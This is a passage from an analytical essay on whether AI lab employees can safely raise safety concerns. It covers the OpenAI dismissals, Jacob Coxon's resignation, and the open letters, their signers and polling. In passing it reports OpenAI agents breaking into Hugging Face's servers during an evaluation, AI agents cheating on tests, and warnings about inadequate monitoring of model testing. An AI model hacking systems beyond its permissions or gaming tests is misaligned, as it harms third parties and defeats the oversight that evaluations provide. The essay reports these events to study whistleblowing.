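Koch stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Firing METR's contact so soon afterwards looks inconsistent with that commitment, but it is weak evidence of motive, because the inquiry had begun before the company signed. Koch also works with AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer.

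Even if contact with METR was the reason, California's SB 53 might not help Korbak. The act protects warnings only when they are made to certain recipients, which don't include outside evaluators, even though companies rely on these evaluators to find catastrophic risks.

#### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about OpenAI's firing of three researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

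The lawmakers' most useful question may be whether OpenAI has fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups and oversight bodies. With the answer and a list of employees who did the same things and kept their jobs, outsiders could compare the two groups, which they cannot do now. The lawmakers asked for replies to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

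Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The same is largely true of these dismissals, since the researchers can describe what they did but OpenAI holds the results of its investigation.

The researchers also wrote in their letter that the dismissals had made their former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They were well placed to hear from colleagues, but they had lost their jobs, wanted the company to change course, and gave no figures.

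Unclear rules could make such fear worse. An employee who knows that a particular document is secret can avoid sharing it and still talk to METR. If she doesn't know what she may share, her safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Doing so would reduce this problem even if the company never reversed its decision to fire them.

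### A warning that brought no punishment and no action

The House Democrats also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The two employees were able to tell the people in charge that they were concerned about losing control of AI agents. Constantin's report of the letter mentions no punishment. OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's servers during an evaluation, so the warning was about the right subject, although better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in.

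The episode could discourage colleagues who heard about it as much as a dismissal would. Whistleblower protection would have helped little, because nobody is known to have retaliated against the two employees. They needed someone with the authority to delay the tests, or a right to take their warning to someone with that authority.

According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. A record of internal reports and what managers did about them would have made the omission easier to notice.

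### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

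Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

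His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so any unvested equity he gave up may have been valuable.

Coxon's case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats critics, because he had already decided to leave. He was also quitting the industry, so he had less reason to care what another AI company would think of him. Anthropic's treatment of colleagues who agreed with him and stayed is better evidence.

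Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day, writing that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he gave his odds of human extinction and said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Fortune reported that a second current employee had also publicly agreed with Coxon.

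Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report on how other colleagues reacted in an internal group chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Another welcomed his decision to take the discussion outside the company.

These messages are some of the clearest evidence against the idea that severe AI risk is hard to raise with colleagues at Anthropic. At least some staff discussed it in a chat that many people could apparently read. They also suggest that speaking publicly was a bigger step, since the employees noticed that someone had finally done so.

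Anthropic's leaders did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Associated Press, whose story Fortune carried. The company had recently said, though not in reply to Coxon, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Fortune, Stanciuc and Egypt Independent mention no penalty for anyone who supported him. If Anthropic had fired its alignment lead for agreeing with a critic, journalists would almost certainly have reported it. They could easily miss a smaller penalty, such as losing a promotion or being left out of meetings.

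The cases of Hubinger and the three OpenAI researchers are too different to show that Anthropic tolerates dissent and OpenAI does not. Hubinger offered an opinion, and his chief executive had publicly given an even higher probability that AI would go very badly. OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling information, and Anthropic might have reacted differently if Hubinger had sent documents to an outside group. OpenAI also has employees who speak about the danger under their own names. One of them, a safety researcher, called for AI companies to slow down in the same week that Coxon resigned. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also said publicly that he was worried about AI wiping out humanity.

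At the same time, worried employees were finding one another without a public letter. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told The New York Times that AI workers had been organising through internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some wanted to persuade executives to pause development. They may have met in private out of fear, or because they wanted to present a joint demand before managers could respond to it.

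### Why some researchers can afford to speak

Researchers who could easily find another job have less to fear from their employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who openly challenge their executives. The companies need these researchers to build better models, and very few are available. Competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

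Leading AI researchers have unusual bargaining power. If a company fires one, it loses her skills, a competitor may hire her, and colleagues who agree with her may leave too. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Many top researchers also have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions on X. Employees told Curi that they had used their influence to change company policy.

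High pay can make it harder or easier to speak up. A researcher with a lot of unvested equity has more to lose by leaving than a colleague with an ordinary salary. Once she has received enough to live on for the rest of her life, the threat of dismissal matters less. Two people in the same job could therefore face quite different pressure depending on how long they have been there.

Scarce skills do not fully protect employees from being fired. OpenAI fired Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic; Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute; and Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Curi presents the dismissals as a sign that the company will accept only limited dissent.

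The evidence about elite researchers may not apply to everyone else. A junior engineer may have few savings, little reputation outside the company and many qualified people who could replace her. She is also less likely to persuade an executive, so she may face more risk for a smaller benefit. Coxon was young and not a famous scientist, but he was resigning. There is no comparable set of junior employees who criticised a company and then stayed.

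Contractors are often even easier to replace, because a company can end a contract or decline to renew it without formally firing anyone. One case collected by AIWI involves more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who label data used to train and check models. They told journalists that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. AIWI lists the case as anonymous. People in less powerful jobs do sometimes report serious problems, but these workers did so without the public profile that Hubinger had.

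Employees on work visas can lose the right to stay in the country if they are fired for speaking up. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave. An engineer in this position might lose her home and her children's school places over a remark that would give a citizen only a few difficult months.

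These groups probably speak up less, but how much less is unknown. Junior staff and contractors may also have fewer concerns to report, because companies tell them less about unreleased models. A useful study would compare people who know the same facts and hold similar views but differ in seniority, type of contract or immigration status.

### Why known cases cannot measure silence

The cases so far can show what people lost by speaking up, but employees who considered it and stayed silent rarely appear in news stories. So ten well-documented dismissals could come from a company where ten people were worried or from one where a thousand were.

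AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI and published 22, six involving named people and sixteen involving anonymous sources. It relied on public information, so its collection would leave out a complaint that a manager suppressed. It did not ask the companies to confirm the facts.

AIWI found that the company changed something in all six named cases. This doesn't show that whistleblowing always works, because a report that leads to a change is more likely to attract attention and be included in the collection. Only one case, that of Daniel Kokotajlo and the signatories of the insiders' 2024 letter, concerns severe AI risk. Others involve a Facebook employee who revealed that the company knew its products caused harm, and a Google researcher who objected to a censored search engine for China.

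Personal outcomes vary widely. Three of the six people founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. AIWI lists Neel Nanda, who signed the 2024 letter, as a current Google DeepMind employee, so signing a warning does not always end a career at the company concerned.

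Known cases can also make speaking up look safer than it is. Suppose a company has 100 worried employees, 10 of whom would lose their jobs if they spoke up. If those 10 recognise the danger, they keep quiet, while the other 90 speak up and nothing happens to them. An outsider would find no retaliation, even though the threat of it had silenced 10 people.

News coverage can make speaking up look riskier than it is. If 90 employees raise a concern and the company fires one of them, journalists will probably report that case and ignore the 89 who went back to work. Readers would see only the person who was punished, although about 1 percent of those who spoke up were fired.

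Anonymous reports reveal some of the missing cases, but even anonymous sources must be willing to take a risk. AIWI found all sixteen within about a year, up to February 2026, which suggests that anonymous reports now outnumber those from named people. OpenAI accounted for six and xAI for five, possibly because these companies had more problems, their staff were more willing to talk, or journalists had better contacts there.

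In one of the OpenAI cases, according to AIWI, the company's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with company records and work out which employees had seen the information. An employee who learns of such a tool may decide that talking to a journalist anonymously is no longer safe, and a collection of cases would not record her decision.

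### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions to each person. Where the answer depends on one side's account, the entry notes it.

| Who | What they said, and to whom | Did the employer know? | What happened next | Employer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | By his account, warned board members about weak security and shared a document with three outside researchers | Yes, by his account | OpenAI fired him in April 2024 | Leaking information, which he disputes |
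| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Opposed sexual content in ChatGPT | Probably, given her senior role | OpenAI fired her in January 2026 | Sex discrimination, which she denies |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI | Talked to METR about the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, this was part of his job | OpenAI fired him on 1 October 2026 | Mishandling sensitive information, which he denies |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Reportedly campaigned inside the company for openness to outside scrutiny | Probably | OpenAI fired her on 1 October 2026 | The same, but she says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it |
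| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Talked to other companies and safety organisations about keeping AI monitorable | Yes, by his account | OpenAI fired him on 1 October 2026 | The same, but he says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Two unnamed OpenAI employees | Told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate | Yes, executives reportedly replied | Testing reportedly continued at speed | The models had to ship on time |
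| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Told the public that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly | Yes, once he posted | He was already resigning | None, because Anthropic did not dismiss him |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence | Almost certainly | No reported penalty | None needed |

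## How open letters are designed and who signs them

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Jasmine Wang all signed. Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few weeks later, with Hubinger's public agreement, and OpenAI fired Wang about two months after the three had signed. In 2024, only 13 people had signed the insiders' letter about the right to warn. The increase may not mean that speaking up had become far easier, because the signers asked for different things and in 2026 some of their employers supported them.

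### How an organiser can make signing easier

The organiser of an open letter can begin by collecting names in private. An engineer who fears that people will lose control of AI, but has never said so in public, can then agree to sign only if enough colleagues do, like the ten employees in the earlier example, so she never has to be the only name on the list. If she trusts the organiser to keep the list secret, she will be less afraid of punishment and of harm to her reputation.

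Coworker.org, a website where employees start petitions, tells its users in *Technical Support and Privacy* that many petition creators feel better about using their real name after a substantial number of coworkers have signed. This is the site's impression rather than a count, but it fits the idea that people have thresholds.

The organiser releases all the names at once. Managers learn about hundreds of signers on the same day, so nobody stands out as the first, and disciplining everyone would hurt the company. A long list also often makes the news, which may encourage people who think speaking up is useless. None of this helps if the employer is willing to punish everyone.

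Most signers of the pacing letter had joined by the end of its first day. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the count that evening, and Willison quoted 1,324 on 2 August. So roughly 190 people signed when they could already see who else had. Some may have been waiting for others to go first, and some may not have heard of the letter sooner.

A short text helps because every extra sentence gives someone a reason not to sign. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) mentions extinction but proposes no remedy, so a researcher who wanted to ban advanced AI and another who only wanted more money for safety research could both agree with it. A signer also has less to defend when colleagues question her, so she worries less about her reputation, and people who only partly share the concern can sign too. But a text with no clear demand gives readers little to act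 on, so someone who keeps quiet because she expects no result has no new reason to speak.

Eminent signatories mostly reduce the risk to an employee's reputation from raising the same concern. The Center for AI Safety opened its 2023 list with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern deep learning, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to laugh at a colleague for worrying about extinction when the company's own chief executive has signed a statement about it. Hinton's signature can't protect an employee's job, but the chief executive's should make her less afraid of being punished for expressing the same general view, though not for criticising the company.

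The first 50 names on the Center's list include 14 people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of them executives, founders or prominent scientists. Their signatures may have given junior staff some protection, but they aren't evidence that junior staff relied on it.

Some people will still refuse to appear by name. An organiser can check where they work and publish only their employer's name. Google and OpenAI employees had this choice in February 2026, when they signed a letter urging their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that more than 450 people had signed, all of them verified current employees, and that about half stayed anonymous.

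Anonymous signing protects people from punishment and embarrassment as long as the organisers keep their records safe. It also makes a signature less informative, because readers can't tell whether the signer trains models or sells advertising. Colleagues can still see how many people signed, but an isolated engineer can't find out whom to talk to.

Confidentiality agreements still bind people who use any of these methods, including those who sign anonymously, so an open letter is a poor place for new evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specific allegations accompanied the insiders' letter in 2024. In the newspaper article about the group, Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

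An organiser also can't do much to get signatures from people who don't share the concern. A respected signatory might persuade a few of them to reconsider, but the rest have no reason to sign.

### Three letters compared

The signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI companies to remove some of the obstacles to speaking up. They asked for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
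2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

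The fourth commitment is the most demanding, because it would sometimes let an insider reveal information covered by a confidentiality agreement. The signers accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going public. Kokotajlo was one of the group's organisers, according to Platformer. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, endorsed the letter but did not sign as insiders.

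The signers of the pacing letter made a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems taking over AI research and improving faster than people can understand or control. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

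Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler used to work at OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reports. Sam Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

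| | *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Insiders' letter, June 2024 | Pacing letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Human extinction | Harms from inequality to human extinction | AI progress beyond human understanding or control |
| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Four commitments on criticism and retaliation | Support for tools to pace AI development |
| Who would have to act | Not specified | AI companies | The US government |
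| Organisers | Center for AI Safety | Current and former insiders | Two nonprofits helped, and OpenAI helped shape the text |
| Signers | More than 350 scientists, executives and public figures | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1,134 employees on the first day |
| Anonymous signers | None among the first 50 names | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Position of employers | Heads of three frontier AI companies signed | The signers were criticising them | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

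The number of signers depends on when someone counted. On the day the 2023 statement came out, Bove (2023) reported over 300 signatories and Roose more than 350. The pacing letter's website showed 1,171 soon after its release, and the comparison with the insiders' 13 uses that figure.

### Who gave their names

Six of the 13 signers of the insiders' letter (46 percent) were anonymous, and current employees were much more likely than former employees to withhold their names. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, compared with one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four current employees all worked at OpenAI.

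These numbers are tiny, and the four OpenAI employees may have had different reasons. But they signed less than three weeks after the public learned about the company's exit agreements, and some of the letter's signers wrote that they reasonably feared retaliation. An employee who had just discovered that OpenAI could threaten her vested equity had an obvious reason to hide her name.

On the evening the pacing letter came out, a GitHub user copied the full list of signers. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous people, so just over three-quarters signed by name. The share who can be identified is slightly lower, because some "named" entries give only a first name or a nickname. One is "Roon", an OpenAI employee well known on X by that pseudonym. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers decided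 the pseudonym was "cooler".

People seem to sign anonymously more often when they are asking their own employer for something. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. All of them signed anonymously, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025). About half of the Google and OpenAI staff who signed a letter to their own leaders about the Pentagon were anonymous. The pacing letter, which asked nothing of the signers' employers, had the smallest share of anonymous signers.

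This pattern is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The letters covered different subjects, and their signers came from different companies. Some who wrote about the Pentagon may have been worried about the government rather than their managers. That same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would keep to the same limits as Anthropic, so his employees were hardly defying him.

Google staff account for roughly a quarter of the anonymous entries on the pacing list, although they made up only 17 percent of all signers. Google had not endorsed the letter, so its staff may have felt less safe than staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta hadn't endorsed it either, and its staff do not seem to have been unusually likely to hide their names.

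### What share of each company signed

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's workforce that had signed. Trask counted the names for three companies on the evening of 28 July and divided each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. The table combines his estimates with akrolsmir's count from the same day and the responses CNN received, published in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

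| Company | Names on the first day | Share of all names | Estimated share of its staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% | Supported the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% | Supported the letter |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% | Did not reply immediately |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate | Declined to comment |

Trask's percentages are rough, partly because LinkedIn counts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The figure for Google is probably too high, because Trask appears to have divided the number of signers from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. At least one signer worked outside DeepMind, in Google Cloud, advising media companies on security.

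By October the number of OpenAI signers had apparently grown to 394, according to Korbak and colleagues' letter about their dismissal. Dividing 394 by the earlier total of 1,171 wouldn't give OpenAI's share of all signers, because the total had also grown.

Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. They may have been more worried, but they had also seen their chief executive and several of his co-founders sign. The month before, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world needed tools to pace AI development, so employees who signed were agreeing with company policy.

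Most people at each of the three companies did not sign. By Trask's figures, about 4 percent signed overall and some 25,000 employees did not. Many of them do not work on AI models, and some must have found the text too strong or too weak, or never opened the message.

### Why 1,171 signatures are not a measure of courage

The pacing letter had 90 times as many signers as the insiders' letter, but that doesn't by itself show that speaking up had become easier, because the two groups asked for different things under different conditions. The insiders told the public that their companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and demanded the right to criticise them. The later signers asked a government to solve a problem that, by their account, no company could solve alone.

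Signing a letter that the employer supports is weak evidence of courage. An engineer at Anthropic who signed the pacing letter was agreeing with Dario Amodei, and one at OpenAI was agreeing with the chief scientist, the chief research officer and a public statement by the company. Both took some risk of looking foolish to friends or a future employer, but very little risk of being punished by their managers.

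When someone signed also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the end of its first day, but people who signed privately beforehand may not have known that they would, so signing could have felt much riskier than it later looked. Altman's remark that OpenAI helped with the language shows only that someone at the company knew of the letter early, and a junior engineer might not have heard about it.

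Employees may also have become more worried about AI between the two letters. A week before the pacing letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An employee who thought the danger was remote in 2024 might have signed because this news changed her mind, whether or not speaking up had become easier.

Some of the signers had already spoken publicly about AI risk. Amodei, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler had signed the insiders' letter by name. Ziegler signed it as a former OpenAI employee and was working at Anthropic by 2026, so his signature evidently had not kept him from working in the industry.

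A letter with a stronger request would be a much better test of whether employees are willing to contradict their employer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign this one when it came out. Any employee of theirs who signed was asking for a ban on something their employer was trying to build. A hundred signatures from current staff on such a statement would be better evidence than a thousand on the pacing letter that raising severe AI risk inside these companies is getting easier.

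### The price of a text that many people can sign

The organisers of the pacing letter worded it to attract people who disagree with each other. According to thezvi, three choices helped. The letter is about preparing to slow AI down, not doing it now. It uses "pace", which sounds milder than "pause" or "stop". It also leaves out the full extent of what could go wrong and avoids the word "extinction".

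Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, thought this went too far. In criticism that thezvi quotes at length, he called the text "softpedaling". The signers opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone on it, the authorities would close it at once.

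Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". A reader could take it to mean stopping models from hacking other companies, while a signer privately meant preventing AI from replacing humanity. He suggested saying instead that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control.

In reply, thezvi agreed that Soares's version was better on the merits but thought many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". He saw the ambiguity as deliberate and worth it.

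The two are arguing about different goals. If the aim is to persuade a government to start work, a long list with several chief scientists on it is valuable even if the signers have different fears. If the aim is to help someone who is afraid to mention extinction, the ambiguity makes the letter less useful. Suppose that 100 people in a company of 1,000 fear extinction and another 300 only want the option of slowing down one day. All 400 might sign the mild text. An engineer among the 100 would learn that many colleagues want to be careful, but not whether 99 of them share her fear or only nine. She would see fewer names on a blunter text, but would learn more from each one.

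The people who signed the pacing letter held very different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

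People who sign a mild letter can hold much stronger views than it expresses, and readers can't tell this from the list of names. In July, Coxon was one of more than a thousand people who signed in favour of tools for pacing. Six weeks later, he told the public that his industry was gambling with people's lives.

### The reasons people give for signing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, then contacted early signers and reported what they heard in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of these signers were mainly worried about AI threatening humanity itself, and many did not expect the pause to happen. They signed for other reasons, such as concern about how fast companies were racing each other. The number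 of signatures was therefore not a reliable count of people who feared extinction or believed in a six-month pause.

Signers of the pacing letter could leave a public comment, and 70 did on the first day. Most wrote about competition or the value of having an option the world might need later. Several went well beyond the text they had signed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely.

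Both wrote under their own names. A mild letter can help people give a much stronger warning of their own, because they can attach it to a statement that more than a thousand colleagues support. It is hard to know whether Scholz would have criticised Google publicly without the letter.

Some commenters cited the views of their company or its leaders, which is safer for an employee than contradicting them. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned that prominent leaders in AI, including DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began with his company's position that humans should stay in control of AI development, and wrote that he strongly agreed.

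Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave as his reason that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made the same argument in more detail, writing that once people in China, the United States and the various companies all see that the others want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible". David Clyde of OpenAI thought it valuable to demonstrate broad agreement. The other 67 comments gave different reasons.

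The Center for AI Safety wanted common knowledge to make concerns easier to voice, while Schulman and Klingner wanted it to help companies and countries act together. The staff who wrote about the Pentagon had a similar aim. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their argument that the government was trying to divide the companies, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

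None of the 70 commenters wrote that they had been afraid to raise the subject before. One anonymous Anthropic employee suggested that people inside the companies were already discussing it, describing a debate about whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. The employee was terrified because society was not prepared for AI, and added that many outsiders still seemed to think its capabilities might be marketing.

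The 70 signers who wrote public comments, 6 percent of the list, were probably the least nervous. Only five of them were anonymous, compared with almost a quarter of all signers. Signers who hid their names because they feared their managers had little reason to write a comment about it.

### Pressure to sign

A letter can also put pressure on people who do not want to sign. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, so those who had not signed were easy to notice. An employee who thought the board was right, or who had no opinion, had to sign anyway or explain herself to colleagues when Altman was probably coming back.

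The pacing letter was far less popular. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign it, so a missing name meant little across the company, though it could mean more in a small team. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, signed, and so did Ethan Perez, who leads a team working on alignment. Someone who reports to either of them might have wondered whether her manager would look for her name. No signer has publicly complained of such pressure, but anyone who gave in to it would have the same reasons to keep quiet as other employees who disagree with their boss.

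Anonymous signing also helps people who don't want to sign. If eight people on a team of ten sign by name, colleagues can't tell whether the other two refused or signed anonymously unless those two say so. This works only if the organisers keep the anonymous names from managers, and if nobody asks the team to sign together in a meeting.

Readers of a published list can't tell reluctant signers from enthusiastic ones. Even some of the signers who chose to comment on the pacing letter expressed reluctance. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted how any government might use such powerful technology. An organiser could learn more by asking every signer, in confidence, how strongly they agree with the text and whether they would have signed if their manager had not.

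## Whether the letters changed public discussion

If the *Statement on AI Risk* made extinction easier to talk about, people who had avoided the subject before May 2023 should have started to raise it and met less ridicule when they did. This is different from more people becoming worried. A politician who has feared AI for years may say so only after hundreds of scientists have, a change that opinion polls would not show. Polls could also show growing fear in a country where engineers still laugh at a colleague who mentions extinction.

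Speeches, news coverage and polls each capture part of such a change. None of them directly measures how hard people find it to speak.

### Two leaders who quoted the statement

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts, then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which summarises climate science for governments.

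Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), also quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He used the word "extinction" nowhere else in the speech. In his own words he said only that humanity might lose control of AI "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told listeners that they need not lose sleep over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously when so many of the biggest developers were giving them themselves.

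Sunak's remarks are the best evidence that the letter helped someone to speak. He could attribute the warning about human extinction to experts without having to defend it himself, and he cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act.

Sunak would probably have discussed the danger without the letter. His government published its own analysis of AI risks on the day of his speech, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Responding to the statement when it was new, Lazar and colleagues noted that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk. Sunak might have given much the same speech, quoting instead Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that May to warn about AI.

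Sunak still drew some mockery despite quoting experts. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested that "Dr Doom" was an apt nickname for him at points in the speech.

In 2026 the pacing letter's vocabulary spread quickly, but it is harder to tell where it came from. Axios reported that the day after the letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to "pace" AI with White House officials. "Pace" was the letter's central word, but OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording, so Altman may have been repeating his own company's language.

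Some officials pointed to events rather than the letters. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, began with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, which the lawmakers called a "warning shot". They could have written that opening even if no employee had signed an open letter.

### What counts of news stories would miss

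A letter signed by famous people is news, so the number of articles about extinction will rise when it comes out. Suppose a newspaper mentions the risk in 10 articles one month and 40 the next, and 27 of the 40 are about the letter. The total has quadrupled, but other coverage has grown only from 10 articles to 13. To find out whether the subject has become easier to raise, a researcher would need to exclude stories about the letter and check whether the rest of the increase remained six months later.

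Anyone counting articles about extinction would also need to read them, because many might be hostile. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to the editorial, also cites a *Washington Post* article from a week later that called the danger "purely hypothetical". Both articles would add to the count, but a worried engineer who read them might feel less inclined to speak.

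News reports can also change a letter's message. The signers of the pacing letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. ABC7 ran a CNN story about them under a headline that described employees as "calling for a slowdown in AI development". Some signers wanted one, but others had said they did not. Anyone who saw only the headline would have overestimated how much the signers agreed on.

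### What the polls show

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its April 2023 poll (YouGov, 2023) came shortly after the letter calling for a six-month pause and eight weeks before the extinction statement.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
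| 2024 | 39% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The share of Americans who were concerned did not rise after the statement. It was three points lower by YouGov's November poll, and lower again when YouGov repeated the question in 2024. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but there is no sign of a lasting increase. YouGov (2025) found a rise between March and June 2025, but this was about two years after the statement, and the June poll had a margin of error of roughly four points.

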